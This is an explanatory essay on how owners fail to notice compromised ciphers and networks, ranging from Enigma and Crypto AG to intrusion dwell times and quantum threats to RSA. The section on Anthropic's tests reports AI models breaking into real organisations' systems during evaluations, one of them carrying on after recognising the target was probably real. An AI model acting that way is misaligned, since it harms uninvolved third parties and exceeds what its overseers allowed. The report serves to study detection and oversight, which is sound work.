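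The evidence that Enigma had been broken was stronger in 1943. Between 3 and 11 August, Allied forces appeared at every U-boat meeting at sea. The same month, a German agent in the US Navy Department reported that the Allies were reading current orders to the U-boats. The German naval command left the question open and again offered its usual explanations, radar and treason. It conceded that the Allies had almost certainly read U-boat ciphers for a short time that year, but thought they had done so only with captured or betrayed keys. According to Times Higher Education's *Misplaced trust in signal security* (2007), Germany's wartime code makers did not accept until 1974 that Enigma had failed.

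Ratcliff's *Search for Security* examines the surviving German navy investigations and finds that the investigators used flawed methods and did not take fairly obvious signs seriously. They asked whether an enemy could break the cipher in theory, and their answer depended on which attacks they could think of. By one German estimate, an attacker would need about 30 messages enciphered with the same settings. In 1944 the navy finally gave the problem to a young lieutenant named Frowein, who showed within a few months that an attacker who knew or guessed 50 letters of a message could recover the key. The navy decorated him and ordered new wheels, but the order came too late to matter.

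### Other victims

German naval intelligence broke Naval Cypher No. 3, which the British, American and Canadian navies used to run Atlantic convoys, and read much of the traffic from early 1942 until June 1943. The British were slow to act, even though their own success against Enigma had shown them that a cipher can fail without its owner noticing. Enigma decrypts finally convinced them that their cipher was broken, because some German orders made sense only if the Germans had read the convoy signals. The British had little chance of seeing this evidence during the months in 1942 when a fourth wheel added to the U-boats' Enigma machines prevented them from reading the U-boats' signals.

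John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, began selling cipher keys to the Soviet Union in late 1967, and the spy ring he built lasted until 1985. In January 1968 North Korea captured an American intelligence ship, the *Pueblo*, with cipher machines on board. Like Germany, the United States relied on changing the keys to make a captured machine useless, but Walker was selling the new keys too. The FBI caught him after his former wife reported him. Nothing in the Navy's traffic had revealed the theft, because decrypting a message with stolen keys does not change the message.

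Some governments bought cipher machines that had already been weakened. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 100 countries, and had many of the machines designed so that the agencies could read the messages. Argentina became suspicious after the Falklands War of 1982. According to an internal CIA history that journalists later obtained, the company sent an expert who blamed an old voice scrambler and assured the Argentines that their main machine was unbreakable. Argentina kept buying the company's machines. In 1992 Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen and held him for nine months, but he did not know the secret.

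### Why inquiries clear the system

An inquiry usually starts from a loss, and most losses have several possible causes. Allied radar was improving in 1943, and so were Allied aircraft and the equipment for locating U-boats by their radio signals. Radar was therefore a partly true explanation for U-boat losses, which made it harder to reject than a complete invention. Investigators who find one sufficient cause have little reason to look for another, even though both may have contributed. Blaming Argentina's old voice scrambler similarly explained the leak while implicating only a minor piece of equipment.

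The people best qualified to judge a cipher are often the people who designed or approved it. Wilhelm Fenner, a senior cryptanalyst at the German high command, had helped develop Enigma's plugboard, and even after the war he would not state as fact that the Poles had broken the machine. He had never seen the captured Polish documents, because an army colleague he was on bad terms with had them. Meyer suggests that senior German specialists may also have been reluctant to believe that a handful of students had done what they could not. When Allied interrogators asked the specialists after the war why they had failed to break Typex, a similar British machine, they argued that Enigma was unreadable too.

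Secrecy inside Germany kept the evidence in separate offices. The navy apparently did not know about the Polish decrypts, and the high command did not know about the agent's report from Washington. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 2% chance that the enemy has broken the cipher, and each piece of evidence is five times as likely if the cipher is broken as if it is secure. Either piece alone raises his estimate to about 9%. Both together raise it to about 34%, if they are independent.

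Replacing a cipher is expensive, so its owner tends to demand proof that it has been broken. One German improvement to Enigma, a wheel with adjustable notches, was ready for production in February 1943, but officials delayed the decision because they still considered Enigma secure. They eventually ordered 12,000 wheels, which were nearly finished when the war ended. The army thought another improvement was too much trouble, and the air force used it incorrectly, which let the Allies solve it.

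The owner of a system should not wait for proof of a leak before replacing it. If a new system costs 10 units and would prevent 100 units of harm from an undetected leak, replacement is worthwhile as soon as the chance of a leak passes 10%. In practice, governments have acted fastest when the evidence was direct. The British army changed all its systems in 1942 after capturing a German radio intelligence company in North Africa. The United States gave its military attaché in Cairo a cipher machine after discovering that his reports had been helping Rommel. Meyer concludes that organisations generally adopt a completely new cipher only after a shock.

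Some tests give the same result whether or not a system has been compromised. A compromised Crypto AG machine still enciphered and deciphered messages correctly, so a customer who tried it out saw nothing wrong. Counting Enigma's possible settings showed only how much work it would take to try them all, which Bletchley did not have to do. The German search for traitors could not clear the cipher either, because investigators who found nobody could still suppose that a traitor had escaped detection.

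### What a quiet year is worth

Absence of evidence is reassuring only if the owner would probably have noticed a break-in. Let p be the owner's initial estimate that somebody has secret access, and d the chance of discovering that access in any month. After n months without a discovery, Bayes' rule gives a new estimate of

p(1 − d)ⁿ / [p(1 − d)ⁿ + 1 − p].

Suppose the owner initially sees a 20% chance of compromise (p) and has a 5% chance each month of detecting an intruder (d). An intruder would go unnoticed for a year with probability 0.95¹², or about 54%. After a year without a detection, the owner's estimate would fall to 0.2 × 0.54 / (0.2 × 0.54 + 0.8), or about 12%. The owner would need more than five years without a detection to bring it down to 1%.

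Better monitoring helps a great deal if it can detect the intruder's method. In the last column of the table, there is a 50% chance that the intruder uses a method the monitoring cannot detect.

| Monthly chance of discovery, if the method is detectable | Estimate after a quiet year, if it certainly is | Estimate after a quiet year, if there is an even chance that it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 16% |
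| 15% | 3% | 12% |
| 30% | 0.3% | 11% |

In the last column, the estimate never falls below about 11%, however long the quiet lasts. More months of the same monitoring therefore add almost nothing, and the owner would learn more from a different kind of check. Germany was in roughly this position, since it kept investigating theft and betrayal.

The formula also assumes that an intruder is equally easy to notice every month. A rival who follows Axelrod's threshold rule does little that anyone could notice until the stakes are high, so a quiet year with little at stake proves even less.

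### How long intruders stay in networks

The Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon seems to have behaved like this. CISA's *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), an advisory from the American cybersecurity agency and its partners, reports that the group kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. The victims included communications, energy, transport and water companies. Once inside, the intruders did very little except study the network and renew their stolen passwords. They mostly used real accounts and tools already on the network, and may have avoided using some accounts outside working hours. The agencies think the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war with the United States. This is an inference, but spies seeking information would have had reason to take more of it.

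Another Chinese campaign, Salt Typhoon, collected information on a very large scale by breaking into the routers of telephone and internet companies. NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), which agencies from 13 countries issued jointly, dates the activity to at least 2021. The intruders had considerable success with publicly known flaws and did not need zero-days. Even so, the agencies said that not knowing how the intruders first got in was a critical gap in their information. The FBI counted victims in more than 80 countries, according to ITPro's *FBI warns 'indiscriminate' Salt Typhoon hacking campaign has hit organizations*.

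In 2020 Russian intelligence hid harmful code in updates to network software from the American company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers received the code, and the intruders went further into the networks of nine US government agencies and about 100 companies. The updates began in March. FireEye, a security company that was itself a victim, raised the public alarm in December, after its staff questioned why a second phone was registered to an employee's account.

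These cases look very different from the usual statistics on dwell time, the time between an intruder entering a network and being discovered. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days for the break-ins that the Google-owned company investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 146 days in 2015, according to Briefly's *M-Trends 2026*, a news summary. For espionage in 2025, the median was 122 days, and intrusions that used a hidden program called BRICKSTORM lasted 393 days on average.

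Part of the long fall in median dwell time probably comes from a rise in extortion rather than better detection. Criminals who lock a victim's files and demand a ransom have to announce themselves, so more extortion shortens the median even if defenders don't improve. In Mandiant's 2025 cases, victims found the first evidence themselves only 52% of the time. The attackers told them 14% of the time, and other outsiders did so 34% of the time.

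The median also leaves out every intrusion that nobody has found. Suppose 100 intruders enter different networks and defenders eventually find 60 of them, half of those within 14 days. The published median would be 14 days, but the median for all 100 is the time it takes to find the fiftieth, which could be many months. If defenders find only 49, more than half remain hidden, so the true median is longer than any case in the data.

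For the same reason, a rising median can be a sign of better detection. When investigators uncover a group that has been hiding for years, its cases enter the figures for the first time. Mandiant attributes much of the latest increase to espionage and to North Koreans who had taken remote jobs under false identities, but the figures do not show whether these intruders were hiding for longer or investigators had got better at finding them.

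Even known intrusions can be hard to date. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so a victim that discovers a year-old intrusion may have no record of how it began. Patient intruders prefer routers and similar devices. These have little storage and cannot run the usual security software, which leaves investigators with few traces (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*).

### Anthropic's tests and their victims

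In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that its own models had been breaking into other organisations. It had been testing how well models could attack imaginary companies, on networks that it believed were sealed off from the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the networks were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that helped run the tests. In three separate incidents, three different models gained access to the systems of three real organisations. In the most serious, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

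Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before it published its account, and neither had noticed the compromise. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) states in its headline that two of the three "didn't even notice", which could suggest that the third did, but nobody had yet reached the third to ask. The models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, so these victims may have been less well defended than most. There are also too few of them to show how often victims miss an attack by an AI model.

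Anthropic's own delay is more relevant to other AI developers. The earliest incident dated from April, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about it until late July. Neither looked until OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then began reviewing 141,006 test runs and identified all three incidents by the next day. The evidence had been in its records for months, but there was almost no chance of finding it because nobody was looking.

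The models too had a rival explanation for what they found, because their instructions said that they were in a simulation with no internet access. One model, Claude Mythos 5, considered early on that its target might be real but dismissed the idea, partly because it took the systems' 2026 date as a sign that somebody had staged them. Another recognised that it was probably in a real company's network and carried on. The newest of the three stopped once it found clear evidence that its target was real. Anthropic warns against concluding much from this difference, since the three were not part of a controlled comparison.

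Anthropic missed what its own models were doing to other people. Detecting a thief who copied its model weights would be a different problem, and the thief would also be trying to hide, which these models were not. But a laboratory that has never found an intruder is in the same position as Germany was, and needs to know how likely it would have been to find one before it treats that record as evidence of security.

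### What would count as a sound test

A sound test gives a different result if the system has failed. In August 1943 the German navy could have tested Enigma by arranging twelve meetings at sea and choosing six by lot. It could have sent the orders for those six by Enigma and given the captains sealed orders for the other six before they sailed. If Enigma was secure, Allied radar should have found both kinds about equally often. If Allied forces had come to all six Enigma meetings and none of the others, the probability of that split by chance would have been 1 in 924.

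This experiment would not distinguish codebreaking from stolen keys, so the navy could add meetings whose Enigma settings only the captain and one staff officer knew. A negative result would not prove much, because a careful enemy might ignore some of the meetings to protect its source. An AI laboratory can run a similar test by planting false research notes where no honest employee would need to look, then watching whether anyone opens them or a competitor acts on them.

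An owner can also measure how likely it is to detect an intrusion. Mandiant recommends using red teams, specialists who attack an organisation at its own request, and timing how long the staff take to respond. The staff who watch the network should not know when the attack is coming. If they catch all 20 trial intrusions, the owner can be 95% confident that they would miss no more than about 14% of intrusions of that kind. The figure does not cover methods the red team never thought of, so it helps to bring in people with no stake in the existing system, as the German navy did too late with Frowein. After its July review, Anthropic was discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

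The logs must go back further than a patient intruder is likely to stay, and the owner should keep them where an intruder cannot delete them. It also helps to decide beforehand how much suspicion would justify replacing the system, because after a bad result the cost of replacement will make almost any other explanation attractive.

No organisation can test everything. The sociologist Erving Goffman suggested that nothing should be trusted when the stakes are high enough. Axelrod replied that something has to be. When a good test is impossible, the owner can still change keys, equipment and procedures on a fixed schedule. As the fourth wheel showed, such a change can shut out an enemy nobody has detected.

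## Secret breakthroughs in codebreaking and the quantum computer

Governments are now making a change of this kind to the ciphers that protect most of the internet. There is no public evidence that anyone has broken these ciphers, but a large enough quantum computer could. A state that secretly built one would have the closest thing to a second Ultra, because it could read messages its rivals believed were safe.

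### Earlier secret leads

In the 1970s, IBM designed the cipher that became the American Data Encryption Standard (DES), with advice from the NSA. By 1974 the designers knew of a powerful attack, differential cryptanalysis. The attacker obtains the enciphered versions of many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. When DES combines the messages with the key, both messages in a pair change in the same way, so the difference between them stays the same and the attacker can follow it without knowing the key. DES also replaces parts of each message using fixed tables, and some differences come out of a table more often than others. With enough pairs, the attacker can work out the key from these small biases.

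IBM chose tables that kept the biases small and, at the NSA's request, did not explain its choice. Critics suspected that the tables hid a deliberate weakness. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the attack and published it in 1990, and Don Coppersmith of IBM confirmed in 1994 that the designers had known about it. The NSA had helped protect DES without revealing the attack. It could also have used the attack against foreign ciphers in the meantime, but whether it did is not public.

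GCHQ, the British agency that succeeded Bletchley Park, first invented public-key encryption. With older ciphers, both sides must share a secret key beforehand. James Ellis of GCHQ argued in 1970 that the receiver could instead publish one key for enciphering and keep another secret for deciphering, and Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. In a toy version, the receiver multiplies the primes 3 and 11 and publishes the result, 33, along with the power 3. To send the number 4, the sender cubes it to get 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The receiver raises 31 to the secret power 7, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. Anyone who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can work out the secret power, so real keys use primes hundreds of digits long.

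Three researchers in America published this method as RSA in 1977. In 1974, Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, found a way for two people to agree on a key in public, two years before Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published it. GCHQ made little use of either idea and kept both secret until 1997.

In 2012, investigators found the spying program Flame on computers in Iran and elsewhere in the Middle East. Flame depended on an unpublished attack on MD5, an old hash function. Its makers prepared two digital certificates with the same hash. A Microsoft licensing system signed the first, which was harmless. Because the signature covered only the hash, it was also valid for the second, which Flame's makers used to disguise the program as a Windows update. Marc Stevens, who had helped publish a similar attack in 2007, found that Flame's makers had used their own variant.

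| Secret lead | Known in secret by | Published or exposed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | 1990 | 16 years |
| GCHQ's version of RSA | 1973 | 1977 | 4 years |
| GCHQ's key agreement | 1974 | 1976 | 2 years |
| Flame's attack on MD5 | 2010 | 2012 | At least 2 years |

Independent researchers ended the first three leads, and the fourth ended because its holder used it. The longest lead began when few people outside government studied ciphers, so a new lead that long is less likely today. But the table, like Grimes's sample, includes only secrets that came out.

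### Reading old messages years later

During the Second World War, Soviet officials in the United States sent coded telegrams home, and the US Army kept copies. Soviet clerks turned words into numbers with a codebook, then added random digits from a pad. Nobody can break this system if the digits are truly random and each page is used only once. But in 1942 the Soviet agency that produced the pads printed thousands of pages twice. When American codebreakers found two messages that used the same page, they could subtract one from the other, and the random digits cancelled out. They then had to reconstruct the codebook.

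This project, later called Venona, began in 1943. In December 1946 Meredith Gardner read a message from 1944 that named scientists on the Manhattan Project, and later decrypts helped identify Klaus Fuchs. Moscow learned of the project in the late 1940s from William Weisband, who worked with the codebreakers, and from the British intelligence officer Kim Philby. Moscow could change its ciphers, but that did not protect the wartime messages already in American files, and work on those continued until 1980.

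"Harvest now, decrypt later" means storing encrypted traffic today to read it once someone can break the cipher. An encrypted internet connection usually starts with a public-key exchange, in which the two computers agree on a temporary key. A spy who records the exchange and the messages can read them all once a quantum computer recovers that key.

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, reduced the danger to three numbers. Let x be the number of years the secrets must last, y the years needed to change systems, and z the years until someone has the machine. Some secrets are at risk if

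x + y > z.

Suppose the secrets must last 15 years, changing to a new cipher takes 7 and the quantum computer arrives in 12. The last message under the old cipher goes out in year 7 and must stay secret until year 22. The computer can read it from year 12, so it is exposed for 10 years. Even a message sent today is exposed for three years, so the owner should have finished the change three years ago.

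Digital signatures are less urgent, because nobody can use a future machine to forge a signature in the past. Most systems that use signatures only need to finish the change before the machine exists. Equipment that checks software with a key built into its hardware is an exception. According to The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026), the NSA warned that such keys may be hard to update during a device's lifetime.

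### How large the machine must be

In 1994 Peter Shor found a fast way for a quantum computer to split a number into its prime factors. His method relies on the repeating cycle of remainders left when the powers of another number are divided by the number to be factored. For example, the powers of 5, divided by 33, leave remainders of 5, 25, 26, 31, 23, 16, 14, 4, 20 and 1 before repeating. The remainder halfway through the cycle is 23. The numbers on either side of it, 22 and 24, share the factors 11 and 3 with 33, respectively. For a real RSA key, the cycle is far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer works on many powers at once and makes them interfere, rather like waves, so that the length of the cycle shows up in the result. Shor's method also breaks elliptic-curve ciphers, which are based on a different problem and use shorter keys.

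Even good qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, fail about once in a thousand operations, and an attack on RSA needs billions of operations. A machine must therefore combine many physical qubits into each dependable "logical" qubit. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key would take 20 million physical qubits. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (2025), Craig Gidney of Google lowered the estimate to under a million qubits running for less than a week. He assumed the same quality of hardware, and the twentyfold reduction came from better algorithms and error correction.

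His figures also show that longer RSA keys are a poor defence, so a defender would do better to change the cipher. Going from 2,048 to 4,096 bits raises the number of logical qubits needed to break the key from 1,399 to 2,692 and multiplies the number of the most resource-intensive operations by about six.

Several groups published lower estimates in 2026. Physics World's *new findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* compares an estimate from Oratomic, a company that would use atoms as qubits, with one from Google. *Quantum Computing in November 2026* (Heffernan, 2026) lists later estimates from the companies IonQ and Alice & Bob, and also promotes a vendor's encryption software.

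| Estimate | Cipher | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| Google, March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | Minutes |
| Oratomic, March 2026 | RSA-2048 | 100,000 | 97 days |
| IonQ, September 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | 19,397 | 25.7 days per attempt |
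| Alice & Bob, October 2026 | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days |

The lowest qubit estimates rely on the most optimistic assumptions or the longest running times. Alice & Bob's design needs qubits that avoid one type of error for about 100 years, but the longest peer-reviewed measurement for a comparable qubit is 22 seconds. The Oratomic estimate had not passed peer review when Physics World described it.

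Existing machines are far smaller. Heffernan gives 98 qubits for Quantinuum's Helios and 120 for IBM's newest Nighthawk. Laboratories have controlled thousands of atoms at once, but they have not run long error-corrected calculations on them. Sceptics point out that Shor's method has factored only tiny numbers so far. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replies in his *Archive for April, 2026* that this is like calling the Manhattan Project stalled in 1944 because it had not yet produced a small nuclear explosion. Once error correction works, the numbers a machine can factor should grow quickly. Experts he trusts told him a code-breaking machine should be possible by about 2029, though he makes no forecast of his own.

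If he is right about the pace, factoring records would give little warning. A quantum computer might go quickly from unimpressive demonstrations to breaking real keys, and a state could hide that last step.

### Whether anyone would announce it

A company that built the first such machine would have strong reasons to announce it, since it needs investors and hopes to sell computing time for chemistry and materials research. An intelligence agency would have reason to keep it secret. According to Aaronson, quantum companies argue that American firms should build one openly before Chinese or Russian intelligence builds one in secret. He compares this to the arguments AI companies have made for racing ahead, and wonders whether it is too convenient. Even if an American company came first, it might sell the machine to the government and say nothing.

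The owner of a secret quantum computer could not read everything. At five days per RSA key, it could break about 73 keys a year. Oratomic's design would break fewer than four. Google's elliptic-curve machine could break about 52,000 a year if each key took ten minutes, but modern systems often create a new key for every connection. One Enigma key, by contrast, let Bletchley read a whole network's messages for a day. The owner would have to choose which stored conversations to decrypt.

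Reading stored traffic would not reveal the breakthrough, as long as the owner had cover stories for any actions it took based on what it read. Forgery would be riskier. A stolen signing key could make spyware look like an official update, but investigators might find the spyware, as they found Flame. Stealing cryptocurrency would be immediately visible to everyone.

Outsiders can follow progress today largely because researchers publish their estimates. At the end of 2025, Aaronson warned in *More on whether useful quantum computing is “imminent”* that researchers would at some point stop publishing them, and might already have done so. He recalled that Otto Frisch published an explanation of nuclear fission in 1939, but that a year later Frisch and Rudolf Peierls sent their estimate of the uranium needed for a bomb only to the British authorities. Aaronson repeated the comparison in *Quantum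 computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, but reported that cryptographers he respects had objected strongly. In their experience it is better to publish, because people do not replace weak ciphers until they are frightened. Unlike publishing a bomb estimate, publishing an attack on a cipher helps the people who need to defend against it.

Google tried a compromise in March 2026. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, it published its estimate but withheld the circuit, the exact sequence of quantum operations. It gave a zero-knowledge proof that it had a circuit that could perform the main repeated step within stated limits. One version used at most 1,175 logical qubits and 2.7 million of the most resource-intensive operations.

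The compromise did not last long. In April the security company Trail of Bits exploited bugs in the proof software to forge a proof of an absurd result, a circuit with none of the resource-intensive operations. The forgery did not show that Google's claim was false. The method stayed secret for 63 days, until André Schrottenloher worked it out with help from Google's figures and earlier papers. Aaronson had expected something like this, because other groups knew a smaller circuit existed and how small it was.

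### What AI has added to cryptanalysis

AI systems have produced new attacks, but none is known to break a widely used cipher. In July 2026 Anthropic described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme under consideration as an American standard. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview developed and checked the attack in about 60 hours. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. For the next version, it cut the work from 2¹⁵⁰ steps to 2¹⁰⁸, which is still far too many to carry out.

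HAWK had been open to public scrutiny since 2022 and had passed two rounds of expert review. Anthropic contacted its designers in June, and they withdrew it 17 hours after the public announcement, according to the newsletter qtonicquantum. A state that found the same weakness could have kept it secret and hoped that its rivals would adopt HAWK. The state would have gained little at first, since it still could not have broken the full-size versions, but it would have known where to look for a stronger attack.

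In November Anthropic announced a more general result about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two new American standards rely on lattice problems: ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Unreleased Claude models found a quantum attack whose running time grows more slowly with key size than that of earlier attacks. At the key sizes in use, however, it is much slower than methods that are already hopelessly slow. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a group of independent cryptographers calls the attack's scale "galactic" and expects others to improve the attack. Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in lattices with extra structure, the kind both standards use, but its other findings raised its confidence in lattices without that structure.

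Anthropic had shared the work privately on 16 November, two weeks before publishing it. During that time, rumours spread that a laboratory could break RSA. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* traces the rumours partly to Aaronson, who wrote that he was "virtually certain" the laboratories had important results. He was right that there was a result, but the public guessed the wrong cipher and greatly overestimated the danger. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) names another likely source, a set of AI-written papers from Google. One expert said the papers proved how long an existing factoring method takes but did not make it faster.

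AI has also reduced the computation needed for attacks that would require a quantum computer. Heffernan reports that in October Claude Mythos 5 spent 53 hours designing a circuit for one step of the elliptic-curve attack. The circuit used 17 times fewer gates than the smallest previous design, but 12% more qubits. In September, an Anthropic engineer used Claude to help factor a 270-digit number on ordinary computers. A 2,048-bit RSA key is more than twice as long, at about 617 digits. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) notes that Claude coordinated the computing and did not find a new method.

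A laboratory may not know at first whether its secret breakthrough is real. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that models are better at producing convincing false results than true ones. An attack like the one on the smallest version of HAWK recovers actual keys, so anyone can check it by running the code. A claim to speed up a calculation that remains infeasible needs careful human review, even if a computer has checked the proof, because the proof may prove the wrong statement. A laboratory that wants to keep its result secret has fewer people to review it.

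### Whether new ciphers remove the prize

The American government has ordered its agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum ciphers, which should resist quantum computers. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* lists deadlines of the end of 2030 for agreeing on keys, the end of 2031 for signatures, and 2035 for the remaining systems. Britain wants planning done by 2028, high-priority systems changed by 2031 and everything by 2035, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic’s findings leave digital identity’s post-quantum transition on track*. Australia's deadline is 2030. Google set its own deadline at 2029, and the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda says nobody had set one that early before.

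These dates may still be too late for long-lasting secrets. Suppose a machine exists at the end of 2029 and an agency changes its systems at the end of 2030. A message sent just before the change that must stay secret for 15 years would be exposed for all 15. Systems that don't change until 2035 would leave new messages open to the machine for six years. The slow repairs after EternalBlue suggest that some owners will miss even that date.

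Once the switch to post-quantum ciphers is complete, a quantum computer would mainly be useful for reading old traffic, which loses value each year. But a secret attack on the new ciphers would become more valuable as more people adopted them. Post-quantum candidates have been broken before. In 2022 researchers broke SIKE in about an hour on an ordinary processor, after experts had thought it promising for years.

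The NSA's behaviour is some reassurance about ML-KEM and ML-DSA. On 2 December 2026 it urged the operators of American national security systems to move faster to a set of algorithms that includes both. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) mentions a deadline of 1 January. The agency would be taking a large risk with American secrets if it knew of a practical attack that others might find. But a rival may already have found an attack that the NSA doesn't know about.

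CIRG recommends hybrids, which combine two ciphers based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. If each cipher had an independent 5% chance of a secret weakness, the chance that both did would be 0.25%. The benefit is smaller when one of them is an elliptic-curve cipher, because a quantum computer would break it, leaving only the other. CIRG also wants systems whose owners can replace a cipher quickly. In Mosca's terms, this shortens y, but only for messages not yet sent.

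## Detecting a hidden programme from indirect signs

A secret method for breaking ciphers may exist only in a few people's heads and notes, but most secret programmes need materials, electricity, money and specialists, and they give off heat or waste. Outsiders who cannot get a spy inside can look for these traces. They can also watch for people who stop publishing, or for odd successes like the convoys that kept avoiding the U-boats.

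### Papers that stopped appearing

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, then a lieutenant, got hold of some recent foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's short biography, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared and concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb. Flerov knew the field well, since he and a colleague had discovered in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* describes how he sent his former chief, Igor Kurchatov, pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb. When Kurchatov did not reply, Flerov wrote to Stalin.

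The silence was good evidence because physicists normally published everything. When Leo Szilard began urging secrecy about chain reactions in the 1930s, other scientists found the idea alien, though they later accepted it, according to Physics Today (1976). The discoverers of plutonium sent two letters to the *Physical Review*, but the details did not appear until after the war, according to Bernstein's *Secrets*. The main alternative to Flerov's explanation was that physicists had moved to other war work, such as radar. That would also have reduced the number of papers on fission, though probably not to zero.

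Flerov could not tell from the missing papers how far the Americans had got. It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw his letter. By the time Moscow recalled Flerov from the front in 1943, intelligence reports had confirmed his inference that the West was working on a bomb. The Soviet government learned much more from spies than from Flerov.

The Manhattan Project's spending was also hard to hide. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war production, asked about a large unexplained project, and the secretary of war persuaded him to drop the matter.

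### Dust from the first Soviet bomb

After the war the United States knew that the Soviet Union wanted an atomic bomb but badly misjudged when it would have one. According to Friedman and Lockhart, General Leslie Groves and Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the American work, once thought the Soviets were a decade away. In 1948 and 1949 the CIA estimated that the most probable date was mid-1953.

The Americans had some useful clues about Soviet nuclear progress. Lowenhaupt's *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent* describes how the CIA tried to follow the programme through scraps of information and the German scientists who had gone to work for it. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the subject, writes that CIA officers also learned a good deal about a plant in Soviet-occupied Germany that made very pure calcium, which the Soviets needed to produce uranium metal. The office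 that estimated Soviet progress did not take this into account.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. On 3 September an American weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska carrying paper filters to catch dust from the air. Northrup and Rock, in an article for the CIA's classified journal, report that one filter gave 85 radioactive counts a minute. The Air Force had recently lowered the threshold for an alert from 100 counts to 50, so this filter would not have triggered an alert under the old rule. A second filter from the same flight gave 153.

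Natural events such as earthquakes had caused the detection system's first 111 alerts. Judged only by that record, the 112th had about a 1% chance of being real. The CIA's *Report of Surveillance* (1949) listed several possible causes for it, including volcanoes and gas from the American plutonium plant at Hanford.

Chemists could test these explanations. A nuclear explosion, unlike a volcano, creates a mixture of radioactive elements that decay at known rates, so the proportions in a sample show roughly when the explosion happened. Ninety-two special flights had collected more than 500 radioactive samples by 16 September, and weather records showed that the air had come from Soviet Asia. Plutonium in Alaskan rainwater later confirmed that the source was an explosion, not a reactor accident.

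Analysts at first found nothing in recordings of sound waves. Once they knew roughly when and where the explosion had happened, they searched the records again and found weak signals at two stations. They used these signals to work out the place, the time and a yield of about 20 kilotons.

Secrecy within the American government kept some analysts from learning any of this. On 20 September, three days before Truman announced the test, CIA analysts repeated that mid-1953 was the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. The system that detected the bomb had nearly lost its funding. By 16 September a defence research board had ordered an end to further spending on it, and officials had to persuade the chairman to reverse the order.

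The Soviet government did not know that the United States could detect a nuclear test. It had hidden its progress quite well, but it could not test a bomb without throwing radioactive dust into the air, and by the time it did so the programme had already succeeded.

### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city with a military biological laboratory. The Soviet government blamed infected meat. The United States suspected an accident at the laboratory but could not prove it. Anthrax also occurs naturally in livestock, so the deaths alone were much weaker evidence of a weapons programme than the radioactive dust of 1949 had been of a Soviet atomic test. In 1988 Soviet doctors visited the United States and convinced some American scientists that the meat story was plausible.

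A map of the victims would have been a better test, because infected meat should make people ill wherever they ate it, while an airborne leak should make them ill downwind. But Soviet security officers had taken the hospital records. After President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible, a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson reconstructed where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

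Even a correct explanation of the outbreak would have revealed little about Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that the Soviet Union set up in the 1970s. It employed tens of thousands of people, and its institutes produced medicines and vaccines while secretly developing weapons from plague and other diseases. Photographs of the buildings were of little help, because equipment for growing bacteria looks much the same whether the product is a vaccine or a weapon. Western intelligence services learned Biopreparat's true scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one institute, defected to Britain in 1989.

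### Adding up weak signs

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 1% chance that a rival has a secret programme, or odds of 1 to 99. She then observes five signs, each three times as likely if the programme exists as if it does not. If the signs are independent, she should multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243. The new odds are 243 to 99, or a probability of about 71%.

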